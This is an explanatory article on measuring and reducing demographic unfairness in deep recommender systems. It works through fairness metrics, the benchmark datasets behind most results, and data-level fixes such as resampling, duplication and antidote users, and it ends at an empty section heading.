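# Reducing demographic unfairness in deep recommender systems by changing the data, the training or the ranking

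## How recommenders come to treat groups differently, and how the difference is measured

A recommender system takes a catalogue too large for anyone to browse, such as one of films, songs, news stories or job openings, and picks the few items that a particular person will probably want. Most use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many others. A deep recommender makes this prediction with a neural network.

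Engineers usually judge a recommender by its average accuracy over all users, which can hide differences between groups. The system may predict men's taste in films better than women's, or work well for people of thirty and badly for people of sixty. It may also repeat stereotypes. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes how Facebook showed certain kinds of job advertisement disproportionately to one gender. Gender, age, race and other personal characteristics that divide users in this way are called sensitive attributes. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) points out that fairness has no universal definition even within this field, and that it concerns both the users who receive recommendations and the item providers, such as musicians or job candidates, who hope to be recommended. For users,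 the usual concern is unequal accuracy.

Three families of methods try to correct the unequal treatment of users. They change the training data, the training itself or the finished ranking.

### From clicks to a ranked list

A recommender learns from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Some services can fill the table with ratings, such as one to five stars, while others have only clicks, plays and purchases. For services without ratings, *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) uses a 1 wherever a user has interacted with an item and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 can mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it.

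From this table the model learns an embedding for every user and every item. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few dozen, that represents the user or the item in all later calculation. If $p_u$ is the embedding of user $u$ and $q_i$ that of item $i$, the model gives the pair a score

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = f(p_u, q_i).$$

In matrix factorization, the standard method before neural networks, $f$ is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A user whose third number is large gets high scores for items whose third number is large. Training, rather than a person, determines what the third number stands for. He et al. replaced the inner product with a neural network so that the model could learn more complicated ways of combining the two embeddings, and they showed that matrix factorization is a special case of their design.

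Training starts from random embeddings and adjusts them, together with the weights of the network, so as to make a loss small. For a table of 0s and 1s the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{(u,i)} \left[\, y_{ui}\log \hat{y}_{ui} + (1-y_{ui})\log(1-\hat{y}_{ui}) \,\right],$$

which grows when the model gives a low score to an item that the user chose, or a high score to one that the user did not. The sum runs over all recorded interactions and a random sample of the empty cells, which stand in for dislikes. After training, the system scores the items that a user has not yet had, sorts them, and shows the best $k$, with $k$ often between 5 and 20.

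Neural collaborative filtering, just described, is one of four architectures that matter here. A variational autoencoder compresses a user's whole row of the table into a short code, adds some random noise, and expands the code into a score for every item. This code serves as the user's embedding. A graph network treats users and items as points and interactions as lines between them. It builds each point's embedding by mixing in the embeddings of its neighbours, then those of their neighbours. A language model takes the user's history as a sequence of words or item codes and predicts what comes next. For any architecture, the base model is the recommender before anyone applies a fairness method to it.

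### How a gap arises without a gender column

The network by He and colleagues takes only two inputs, a user ID and an item ID. It has no field for gender or age, but differences between groups can still arise in several ways.

One cause is the size of the groups. The training loss is a sum over all users, and short embeddings can hold only a limited number of patterns. If seven users in ten are men, an adjustment that helps each man a little and hurts each woman by the same amount lowers the total loss. *The demographics of cool* reports a similar pattern, in which several recommenders were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups, which raised their overall results without extra benefit to anyone else. But Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found that differences in accuracy between demographic groups on two data sets sometimes followed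 group size and sometimes did not. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found the reverse on a small music data set, where all ten of their base models served the smaller gender group better, and the difference was statistically significant in seven cases.

Activity also matters, because the loss is summed over user-item pairs rather than users. A user with 500 recorded films has about 25 times as much influence on the shared weights as a user with 20, and the model has far more data for learning that user's own embedding. If men on a film site rate more films than women do, men will tend to get better recommendations even if the two groups are the same size.

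People with mainstream tastes are also easier to serve, because a popular film has thousands of interactions from which the model can learn to place it precisely, and it is a safe guess for almost anyone. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) finds that total usage and the popularity of what people consume are both strong predictors of how well a recommender works for them, and that both vary between demographic groups. The usual tests also favour popular items, which makes the problem worse to an unknown degree. Ekstrand and colleagues call the interaction between that bias and demographic differences complex and probably harmful.

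Stereotypes can also enter a recommender through accurate data. A careers site may correctly record which vacancies women and men clicked on, but those clicks may reflect decades of unequal hiring. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, class this as pre-existing bias, which perfect sampling would not remove. They also describe a feedback loop in which the recommender influences what people click on, and those clicks become the next round of training data. A model that steers women towards lower-paid work might predict women's clicks exactly as well as men's, so comparing its accuracy for the two groups would not reveal the steering.

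Deleting the gender column, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not reliably prevent unfairness, because other data can carry the same information. Vassøy and Langseth (2023) report in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the field has widely rejected the approach for this reason. Pitoura and colleagues give the example of a postal code that reveals ethnicity where most residents of a district belong to one ethnic group. In a recommender, viewing history is a powerful proxy for gender because many weak clues add up. Suppose men are twice as likely as women to have watched each of ten films. If the choices are independent and the two groups are equally large, someone who has watched all ten is about a thousand times as likely to be a man as a woman ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). Training tends to produce embeddings with directions that help to predict choices, and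 where choices differ by gender, one of these directions will tend to line up with gender. Deleting the column also leaves the operator unable to find out whether a gap exists between the groups.

### Three goals

Researchers have pursued three different goals in the name of fairness to users. Below, $A$ and $B$ are two groups, such as women and men, and $s_u$ is the group of user $u$.

**A small utility gap.** Here the aim is that the recommender should be equally accurate for both groups. To measure accuracy, researchers hide part of each user's history, often the most recent fifth, train the model on the rest, and check whether the hidden items turn up in the recommended list. The common score is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. If $rel_j$ is 1 when the item in position $j$ is among the hidden ones,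 and 0 otherwise, then

$$DCG@k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad NDCG@k = \frac{DCG@k}{\text{best possible } DCG@k}.$$

A hit in first place earns 1 point, in second place 0.631, in third place 0.5. The utility gap is the difference between the group averages:

$$\Delta = \left|\, \overline{NDCG}_A - \overline{NDCG}_B \,\right|.$$

*Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023), for example, ranks fairness methods by this difference. Some papers keep the sign, which shows which group gets better recommendations. Systems that predict star ratings are measured by error instead of NDCG, so the sign has the opposite meaning because lower error is better.

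**Recommendation independence.** Now the aim is that scores or recommended items should have the same distribution in every group, whether or not the groups like the same things. For the top-$k$ list $R_u$ of a user this means

$$P(i \in R_u \mid s_u = A) = P(i \in R_u \mid s_u = B) \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

One can measure the departure from it by taking, for each item, the share of group $A$ and the share of group $B$ that receive it, and averaging the absolute differences over the catalogue. For scores, many papers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

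$$KS = \sup_x \left|\, F_A(x) - F_B(x) \,\right|,$$

where $F_A(x)$ is the proportion of scores in group $A$ that are no higher than $x$. The two measures can disagree. Let a model give every man 0.9 for a war film and 0.1 for a romance, and every woman the opposite. Each group then has the same mixture of high and low scores, so $KS$ is zero, while no man and no woman has the same film at the top. Vassøy and Langseth distinguish global parity, which allows differences over single items to cancel out, from the stricter parity item by item. The weakest version only matches the average score of the groups. Adding a constant to every woman's scores achieves that and leaves the order of every list as it was.

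**Neutral representation.** The third aim concerns the inside of the model: a user's embedding should not reveal the sensitive attribute,

$$P(s_u = A \mid p_u) = P(s_u = A).$$

To test this, researchers freeze the trained recommender and train a separate classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the embedding. The attacker's accuracy means little without a baseline, because if 70 per cent of the people in a data set are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 70 per cent of the time. Most papers therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attacker ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A low AUC shows only that this attacker failed, and a stronger one might succeed.

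If the embedding carries no information about gender, and the score depends on the user only through the embedding, then the scores cannot depend on gender either. A perfectly neutral representation therefore guarantees recommendation independence. Vassøy and Langseth make this point but treat the two goals separately because their methods and tests differ so much. Recommendation independence does not guarantee a neutral representation, and neither goal requires accurate recommendations.

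Papers use the term "demographic parity" for different measures. Pitoura and colleagues use it to mean that every group has the same chance of the favourable outcome, which in a recommender is a form of recommendation independence. Boratto and colleagues use it for the utility gap, the difference in accuracy between groups. A table column headed "DP" could report either, so the reader has to look up the formula.

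### A worked example

Suppose a film service has four users, two women (Ana and Bea) and two men (Carl and Dev), and four films: Heist, Chase, Waltz and Letters. Each user has two hidden films that a good recommender should find. The base model recommends Heist, Chase and Waltz, in that order, to every user.

| User | Hidden films | DCG@3 | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Waltz, Letters | 0.500 | 0.307 |
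| Bea | Chase, Waltz | 0.631 + 0.500 = 1.131 | 0.693 |
| Carl | Heist, Chase | 1 + 0.631 = 1.631 | 1.000 |
| Dev | Heist, Waltz | 1 + 0.500 = 1.500 | 0.920 |

With two hidden films, the best possible DCG is 1.631, reached when both are at the top of the list. The last column shows DCG divided by that number. The women average 0.500 and the men 0.960, a very large utility gap of 0.460. But recommendation independence holds perfectly, because everybody has the same list and so every film goes to the same share of women as of men.

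Suppose a second recommender puts each user's own two films first and fills the third place with another film. Ana gets Waltz, Letters, Chase; Bea gets Chase, Waltz, Letters; Carl gets Heist, Chase, Waltz; Dev gets Heist, Waltz, Chase. Every NDCG is 1, so the utility gap is zero. But now only the men get Heist and only the women get Letters, while everyone gets the other two films. The difference in shares, averaged over the four films, is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, up from 0. The accuracy gap has closed, but the recommendations are no longer independent of gender. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the items are, since few people would object to this difference in films but many would if Heist and Letters were occupations.

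The uniform lists can also occur when the embeddings reveal gender. Suppose both women have the embedding (1, 1), both men have (1, −1), and every film has an embedding of the form $(a_i, 0)$. The inner product is then $a_i$ for all four users, so their lists are identical, but an attacker can always infer a user's gender from the second number in that user's embedding.

A gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy of each group beside it. If the first service had served the men as badly as the women, at 0.500, the gap would also have been zero, but overall NDCG would have dropped from 0.730 to 0.500 with nobody better off. The conflict between goals also occurs outside tiny examples. Boratto and colleagues found on real data that lowering the utility gap does not necessarily make scores depend less on the group, and that making scores depend less on the group does not necessarily lower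 the gap.

### Where a correction can act, and when it needs labels

A company can reduce unfairness by changing the data, the training or the ranking. All three approaches need demographic labels at some point, and when an approach needs them often determines whether the company can use it.

Pre-processing changes the training data before the model learns from it, for instance by removing some interactions or adding invented ones. It needs labels only while the data is being prepared, not during training or when the service is running. Li and colleagues see an advantage in that any model can learn from the altered data. The drawbacks they list are that the loss of accuracy is unpredictable, that unfairness may persist on new data, and that someone must have the technical means and the legal right to alter the data.

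In-processing changes the training objective, the training procedure or the learned representation. Often it adds a second term to the loss,

$$L_{total} = L + \lambda\, L_{fair},$$

where $L_{fair}$ might be the utility gap or the success of an adversary that tries to guess users' gender during training. The fairness weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts against accuracy. Labels are necessary as long as training lasts, at least for the users on whom the fairness term relies, but usually not afterwards. There are exceptions. Several early methods that Vassøy and Langseth describe learn a separate set of parameters for each group, and such a system has to know a user's group in order to choose the right set. Neutral representation is out of reach for the other two families, according to the same survey, because nobody can achieve it without altering the model.

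Post-processing changes the scores or lists that a trained model produces. It works with any base model and requires no retraining, but it can use only that model's output. A typical method adds a correction to the predicted ratings of one group, or reorders lists so that the group averages move closer together. Such a method requires the user's group when it produces a list, so a service that has gender data for only some of its users cannot correct the lists of the rest in this way.

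Research has spread very unevenly over these families. Vassøy and Langseth found 47 peer-reviewed papers from January 2016 to October 2022 that proposed a new method for fairness towards users and measured its effect. In-processing dominated throughout the period, post-processing was much less common, and only three papers used pre-processing. Two of those three train artificial users whose ratings shift the recommendations of the real ones. The third adds or removes items in real users' histories so that gender is harder to infer from them. The count somewhat understates interest in changing the data, because the survey left out studies that altered the data without proposing a formal method or reporting the resulting fairness.

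### The data behind most of the results

Measuring any of the three goals requires a public data set in which users have stated their gender or age, and few exist. Of the 47 studies, 27 used a version of MovieLens and eight used a version of Last.fm. No other data set with demographic labels appears in more than three studies.

MovieLens is a film-recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) contains 1,000,209 ratings of roughly 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. About 72 per cent of them are men. The dataset records gender as one of two values, age in seven bands, and occupation. Users gave these details voluntarily and GroupLens did not check them. Everyone in the dataset has rated at least 20 films, so it leaves out the people with the shortest histories, whom a recommender probably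 serves worst. The larger release that followed has ten million ratings but no demographic information, according to GroupLens' *ml 10m README*, so fairness researchers have had to keep using the older one.

The Last.fm datasets record what listeners played on a music service, along with their gender and age where they gave them. Last.fm-360K covers about 360,000 people and Last.fm-1K just under 1,000. Each research team converts plays to ratings in its own way. Boratto and colleagues added up each listener's plays per artist, took logarithms and rescaled the results to run from 1 to 5. They kept only listeners with a plausible age, a stated gender and at least 20 artists, which left 268 people from Last.fm-1K. The smaller gender group can therefore have at most 134 members, so a few unusual listeners can noticeably change its average NDCG. The team could not use Last.fm-360K because many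 of the published methods needed too much computing power.

Films and songs are also a low-stakes test of fairness. Vassøy and Langseth note that steering women towards certain films is less serious than steering them towards badly paid jobs, but data sets on careers are rare, partly because such records are too sensitive to publish. None of the 47 studies tested its method on live users. In a test on old records, a recommender gets no credit for suggesting a film that someone would have loved but had not yet discovered, and nobody can tell from the records whether this happens more often to women or to men.

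## Balancing the training data by gender and age

The simplest way to change the training data is to give each group an equal share of it. If a recommender serves women badly because its training data includes few of them, training it on as many women as men should help. Ekstrand and colleagues tried this in 2018 on MovieLens 1M and both Last.fm data sets. They trained five recommenders, none of them deep. Two are not personalized: one recommends the most popular items and the other those with the highest average rating. Two are nearest-neighbour methods, one based on people with similar histories and the other on items that the same people chose. The fifth, FunkSVD, is a form of matrix factorization.

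Accuracy differed significantly between women and men for both films and music, and between age groups for one of the two. Three years later, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the analysis in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* and again found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and that accuracy fell steadily with age.

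Ekstrand's team randomly sampled the training interactions without replacement so that both genders were equally represented, then retrained the recommenders. This balances the data by discarding some of the larger group's interactions. According to Boratto and colleagues, who later re-ran the method, the original experiments showed smaller differences between the genders after resampling. Ekstrand's team judged this by eye from each group's average NDCG. The gap could have narrowed without recommendations improving for women, and a recommender trained on less data will usually lose some accuracy for everybody.

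### Dropping, duplicating and reweighting

The three ways to balance a training set are to discard data from the majority group, to duplicate data from the minority group, and to leave the data unchanged but multiply the minority group's part of the loss by a weight. Some researchers combine duplication with adversarial training.

Suppose a music service has logged interactions with 150 tracks for each of 800 men and 100 tracks for each of 200 women. Women are 20 per cent of the users but supply only 14 per cent of the interactions.

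| Training set | Men's interactions | Women's interactions | Women's share of the loss terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120,000 | 20,000 | 14% |
| Drop 600 of the men | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Use every woman four times | 120,000 | 80,000, of which 20,000 are distinct | 40% |
| Give every woman a weight of 4 | 120,000 | 20,000, each counted four times | 40% |

Dropping men discards 90,000 of the 140,000 interactions, and with them much of what the model could have learned about tracks that women also play. Duplicating women's listening histories keeps every interaction but adds no information, and it makes the model more likely to memorise those 200 women's histories instead of learning what women in general like. Reweighting has the same effect on the total loss as duplicating, without the longer training time. The results can still differ, because copies of an interaction appear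 at different points in training and with different randomly chosen "dislikes".

Women still have less than half the influence in all three cases, because each woman has a shorter history. Equal influence would require a weight of 6 instead of 4. Anyone who reports "balanced" data therefore has to say whether they balanced people or interactions.

### Why equal numbers need not mean equal accuracy

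Balancing works by shifting a compromise. Imagine that the model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, that the best value for men is 0 and for women 1, and that a user's error is the squared distance from the best value. With 80 men, 20 women and a weight $w$ on the women, training minimises

$$80\,\theta^2 + 20\,w\,(1-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{20w}{80+20w}.$$

Without weighting, $\theta$ is 0.2, which gives men an error of 0.04 and women 0.64. A weight of 4 moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and everyone's error to 0.25. The gap closes, but the average error over all 100 people rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

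Suppose that women's choices are also harder to predict, and that this adds 0.30 to each woman's error whatever the value of $\theta$. Equal weight for the two groups then leaves men at 0.25 and women at 0.55. Raising the weight to about 7.4 would equalise the errors, but both groups would end up at 0.42, and the men started at 0.04. Balancing can remove only the part of a gap that comes from the compromise. That part may be small in a deep model, which has many adjustable numbers and can often fit both groups at once.

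Much of the gap may come instead from total usage and the popularity of what people choose, the two strong predictors of accuracy in Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson's reproduction. Dropping some of the men or copying some of the women changes neither. A woman with 20 recorded films still has 20 when the data set contains her four times, and if few people have watched her favourite film, the model still has little data on who else might like it. Usage and popularity are only correlated with accuracy, and heavy users may be easier to predict for reasons other than the length of their histories. But the correlations give a reason to doubt that the number of women is the main problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Roger Zhe Li likewise holds that treating users equally in training does not produce equal quality, and that the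 effect of biased data depends on the model.

### Duplicating women's listening histories

Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, tested duplication and reported the accuracy of the recommendations for each group. They collected a new data set from Last.fm and used a subset of 15,557 men, 4,415 women and about 100,000 tracks. The men had listened to an average of 153 of these tracks and the women to 101.

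The team divided the users into five groups. In each round they trained on three, chose the model's settings on the fourth and tested on the fifth, so that every user was tested once. For each test user, the model received 80 per cent of the history and had to predict the rest. In the balanced version, the team duplicated women's complete histories in the training data until there were as many women as men, so each woman appeared about three and a half times on average. They did not alter the validation or test users. Because they never tested on the women whose histories they had copied in the same round, any benefit had to come from the model learning more about women's listening in general.

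They tested six recommenders. One recommends the most popular tracks to everyone. ItemKNN and SLIM use similarities between tracks, and ALS and BPR are methods for training matrix factorization models. The only deep model is MultiVAE, a variational autoencoder. The table gives NDCG@10 before and after duplication.

| Model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.049 → 0.051 | 0.045 → 0.044 | 0.004 → 0.007, in women's favour |
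| ItemKNN | 0.259 → 0.250 | 0.313 → 0.304 | 0.054 → 0.054 |
| BPR | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.129 → 0.124 | 0.012 → 0.008 |
| ALS | 0.205 → 0.204 | 0.251 → 0.248 | 0.046 → 0.044 |
| SLIM | 0.315 → 0.312 | 0.378 → 0.372 | 0.063 → 0.060 |
| MultiVAE | 0.173 → 0.166 | 0.197 → 0.188 | 0.024 → 0.023 |

Melchiorre and colleagues conclude that duplication made the recommenders marginally fairer and did little harm to accuracy. They are right about the gap, but women's NDCG fell in all five personalised models, and where the gap narrowed, it was because men's fell further. Only the most-popular list improved for women, because copying their histories moved their favourite tracks up the chart, and that list already suited them slightly better than it suited men. The results for recall, the share of hidden tracks that the model finds, are nearly the same. Women gained 0.001 with BPR, stayed level with ALS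 and lost with the other three personalised models.

MultiVAE fared worst under balancing. Its overall NDCG fell from 0.192 to 0.183, a statistically significant loss, and the gap remained about an eighth of the average. This is only one deep model on one data set, so other deep recommenders may respond differently, but there is no sign here that they benefit more than simpler ones.

The small number of women is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because adding copies of women's data until the training set held three and a half times as many women did not help them. Adding real women might still have helped. Unusual taste is also an unlikely explanation, because the most-popular list suited women slightly better than men, which suggests that women's listening was, if anything, more mainstream.

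The length of the histories fits the results better. At test time the models had about 122 tracks from the average man and about 81 from the average woman, and duplication did not change that. History length also affects the measurement. With a fifth of each history hidden, there were about 31 tracks to find for the average man and 20 for the average woman, and ten recommendations are more likely to match some of 31 tracks than some of 20. NDCG@10 does not correct for this once a user has ten or more hidden tracks. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring rather than from worse recommendations. Measuring how much would require cutting all histories to the same length before testing, which this experiment did not do.

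The choice of settings may also have put the women at a disadvantage. The team picked the version of each model with the best average NDCG on the validation users, nearly four in five of whom were men. This favoured settings that worked well for men, even though training was balanced.

### Balancing the examples for a language model

A language model learns from written examples, so one can choose how many examples to take from each user. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) did this in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, using MovieLens 1M and Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In each example, the prompt lists up to ten films that a user liked, and the answer lists the films that the user liked next. The model can only answer with titles from the catalogue, because at each step the software blocks any continuation that does not lead to one.

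The team counted ratings of four or five stars as likes and kept the 4,995 users who had at least 22 of them, 3,620 men and 1,375 women. The standard training set takes 20 examples from every user, 99,900 in all. The gender-balanced set splits the same total equally between men and women, averaging 13.8 examples per man and 36.3 per woman. This drops some of the men's examples and comes close to duplicating some of the women's, since 36 examples from a short history must overlap heavily. Another set balances users under 35 against older ones, averaging 17.6 examples per younger user and 23.2 per older one. The training prompts never state a user's gender or age.

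For the test, the model takes ten films from a user's history as input and recommends ten more. The hit rate is the percentage of users whose last liked film is among the recommendations, and the gap is the difference in hit rate between the two groups.

| Balanced attribute | Hit rate | Gap between the groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 12.47% → 11.32% | 0.45 → 1.21 |
| Age | 12.47% → 12.39% | 0.69 → 0.38 |

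Gender balancing made both numbers worse, while age balancing narrowed the gap and barely worsened the other number. Goksu and colleagues also tested how much each user's list changed with the gender stated in the prompt. They compared the list for "male" with the list for "female" by dividing the number of films that appeared on both lists by the number of distinct films across the two. The average fell from 0.811 to 0.792 after gender balancing, so the model had become slightly more sensitive to the word. The corresponding figure for age rose from 0.841 to 0.847 after age balancing. For both attributes, balancing widened the difference between groups in how much their lists changed when the prompt stated the attribute.

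The published gap has no sign, so it does not show whether women or men had the higher hit rate. However, the overall hit rate and the group sizes are known, so the change for each group can be calculated in all four possible cases, with either group ahead before balancing and either group ahead after it. Across these cases, men's hit rate fell by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. Women's fell by up to 2.4 points and, in the most favourable case, rose by 0.05, which is less than one woman out of 1,375. As in the music experiment, giving women more weight in training brought them almost no benefit.

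The changes in the gaps may be noise, even though balancing appeared to work for age and not for gender. With groups of this size, the difference between two hit rates has a standard error of about one percentage point. A gap of 0.45 points corresponds to about six women and a gap of 1.21 to about 17. All four gaps in the table are compatible with no real difference between the groups. The fall in the overall hit rate is harder to dismiss, because the model found the right film for about 565 users instead of 623. But the team trained each version only once, and another random seed might have given a different result.

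The two interventions also differed in size. Women supplied 27.5 per cent of the examples in the standard version, so raising their share to half meant replacing about 22,000 examples from men. Older users already supplied 43 per cent, so balancing by age meant replacing only about 7,000. A change three times as large could easily reduce accuracy more, even if there is nothing special about gender, though its size would not explain a wider gap between groups. One could test this by replacing only 7,000 of the men's examples with women's and checking whether the loss of accuracy shrinks.

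A third possible explanation is that the standard version was already balanced by user activity. Every user supplied 20 examples and every test prompt contained ten films, so people with long histories had no extra influence on training and gave the model no extra information at test time. If unequal activity causes much of the usual gender gap, gender balancing would have had little left to correct. The small initial gap of 0.45 points fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the study also excluded the least active users and used a different model and a different score from earlier studies. The data supports only the narrower conclusion that gender balancing had a visible drawback and no visible benefit in this experiment.

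*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, a position paper by Ekstrand and Maria Soledad Pera (2022), gives a more general reason to look beyond each group's share of the data. Users do not normally compete for good recommendations, since a better list for one person takes nothing from another. Ekstrand and Pera therefore see the gap between groups as a symptom of the system serving some people badly. Methods that aim only to reduce the gap can put the groups into competition and make the majority worse off. They would rather find and fix the cause. For example, if a music service works badly in one region because it has poor information about the songs there, the company should improve that information.

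Goksu's team tried something similar, although not to test this argument. They kept the 20 examples per user and added 7,683 questions and answers about the genres and plots of films. The hit rate fell from 12.47 to 12.24 per cent, while the gender gap fell from 0.45 to 0.10 points and the age gap from 0.69 to 0.32. This version needs no demographic labels. Its gains are as uncertain as the other changes in the gaps, because they also come from a handful of users and a single training run. The model also had more examples to learn from than the standard version.

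## Adding artificial users and interactions to the data

Copying women's histories gives a recommender no new information. Artificial data might help more, if researchers can work out what to add. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) proposed "antidote data". The name plays on data poisoning, in which attackers feed false ratings to a recommender, for instance to promote a product. The researchers add a few artificial users, whose ratings they choose to make the recommender fairer to real users. They leave the real ratings and the recommender's code unchanged.

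### Choosing an invented user's ratings

The calculation has two levels. The inner level is ordinary training. The base model is matrix factorization for star ratings, which looks for the user embeddings $p_u$ and film embeddings $q_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,j)} (x_{uj} - p_u^\top q_j)^2 + \mu\Big(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_j \|q_j\|^2\Big).$$

Here $x_{uj}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave film $j$, and the first sum covers all known ratings, both real and artificial. The second term keeps the embeddings small so that the model does not fit noise in the data, and $\mu$ sets the term's strength.

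The outer level chooses the invented ratings to minimize an unfairness measure $R$ after this training has finished. For group fairness, $R$ is the variance of the groups' average squared errors. Only real ratings count towards $R$.

The invented ratings do not appear in $R$ at all, so the outer level needs to know how they affect it through training. Rastegarpanah and colleagues trace the effect in three steps. A change in invented user $a$'s rating of film $j$ moves the film's embedding, this alters the ratings that the model predicts for real users, and those predictions determine $R$:

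$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde{x}_{aj}} = \sum_{u} \frac{\partial R}{\partial \hat{x}_{uj}}\; p_u^\top S_j^{-1}\tilde{p}_a, \qquad S_j = \sum_{u \text{ rated } j} p_u p_u^\top + \sum_{a} \tilde{p}_a \tilde{p}_a^\top + \mu I.$$

The tildes mark invented users. The product $S_j^{-1}\tilde{p}_a$ is how far and in what direction the film's embedding moves when the invented rating rises slightly. Multiplying by $p_u$ converts this into a change in user $u$'s predicted rating. The matrix $S_j$ grows with the number of people who rated the film, so an invented rating moves a popular film's embedding less than an obscure one's. The formula is approximate because it ignores the smaller resulting changes in the real users' embeddings.

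The algorithm starts from arbitrary invented ratings, trains the recommender, computes this gradient, and moves each invented rating slightly in the direction that lowers $R$. It then moves any rating outside the permitted scale to the nearest limit, retrains, and repeats until $R$ stops falling.

Suppose three men rate a film 5, one woman rates it 2, and a simple model predicts the film's average rating for everybody. It predicts 4.25, with a squared error of 0.56 for each man and 5.06 for the woman. Adding one invented user with rating $x$ changes the prediction to $(17+x)/5$. Lowering $x$ by 1 lowers the prediction by 0.2, which reduces the woman's error and increases the men's, so the outer level keeps lowering $x$. It stops at $x = 0.5$, where the prediction is 3.5 and everyone's squared error is 2.25. The gap has closed, but the average error has risen from 1.69 to 2.25, much as it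 did with reweighting. A real model has several numbers per film and makes different predictions for different people, so a better outcome is possible.

### Five invented users among a thousand

Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 most active users and 1,000 most frequently rated films of MovieLens 1M. They held out a fifth of each user's ratings for testing. With five invented users, group unfairness on the held-out ratings fell from 0.0088 to 0.0035. Overall accuracy also improved, and the error fell for every group. Adding more invented users did not help, and with 50 unfairness was 0.0045.

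But the groups in this experiment were film genres. Documentaries and horror films started with the largest errors and improved the most. The experiment therefore shows that a few artificial users can even out errors between groups of items. It did not test whether they can do the same between women and men.

The team also tried to even out errors between individual users, and a shortcut worked better than the full optimisation. The shortcut computes the gradient once for a single invented user, sets each rating to the lowest or highest value according to the gradient's sign, and copies that user as often as the budget allows. Adding twenty copies lowered the variance of users' errors on held-out ratings from 0.1087 to 0.0800. With the same budget, the full optimisation from random starting points raised the variance to 0.1157, probably because it fitted the invented ratings too closely to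 the training data.

The five artificial users have more influence than their number suggests because each rates all 1,000 films, mostly at one end of the scale. In another experiment, Rastegarpanah and colleagues used antidote data to make predicted ratings less polarised. Ten artificial users among 1,000 changed the top recommendation for 84 per cent of the real users, while the typical error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The real users' lists may have changed just as much in the fairness experiments, which measured only rating errors and did not check whether the lists improved.

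Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation*, later tested antidote data on MovieLens, with women and men as the groups. NDCG@10 was 0.226, against 0.249 for an ordinary matrix factorization model, and the gap in correct recommendations between the genders was slightly larger. They did not try it on their larger Last.fm data set because the optimisation took too long. Every outer step needs another round of training, which is a serious obstacle for deep models. The formula for $S_j$ also requires solving directly for a film's best embedding with the user embeddings fixed, which is possible in matrix factorization but not in a deep network.

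### Borrowing preferences from the other group

Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that whatever a member of one group likes or ignores, members of the other group like or ignore something similar. They use this assumption instead of searching for the best artificial data.

The base models train on triples, each consisting of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. They learn to score the chosen item higher. To create artificial data, the method takes one triple from a woman and one from a man, and gives each person slightly altered versions of the other's chosen and unchosen items. An altered item is the original's embedding with a small amount of noise added to each number, so it does not correspond to a real film or song.

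Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the model fixed and adjusts the noise so that the borrowed preferences fit the model's existing scores as closely as possible. The second trains the model on a mixture of real and borrowed preferences, with a cap on how many items it replaces. Both steps minimise the usual recommendation loss. Unlike antidote data, the method uses no fairness measure, so any gain in fairness has to come from the assumption. Because the invented items exist only as embeddings and change throughout training, the method falls between pre-processing and in-processing.

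Chen and colleagues tested it on MovieLens 1M and on a Last.fm data set with 139,371 users. The table gives their results for a graph network, the most accurate of their base models.

| Data set | NDCG@10 | Gender difference in recommended items | Gender difference in correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.260 → 0.243 | 0.639 → 0.604 | 0.703 → 0.677 |
| Last.fm | 0.132 → 0.127 | 0.632 → 0.548 | 0.658 → 0.579 |

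On MovieLens, the method lowered accuracy by nearly 7 per cent and reduced the two differences by 6 and 4 per cent. The trade-off was better on Last.fm, where accuracy fell by 4 per cent and the differences fell by 13 and 12 per cent.

The table does not show whether recommendations became more accurate for women, because neither measure is the utility gap. Another weakness is that both measures compare counts rather than shares of each group. For each item, they divide the difference between the number of women and the number of men who receive it by the total. In MovieLens, where 72 per cent of users are men, an item that everybody received would score 0.43 rather than 0. A model could therefore get a better score by recommending a film to a larger share of women than of men.

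### When tastes really differ

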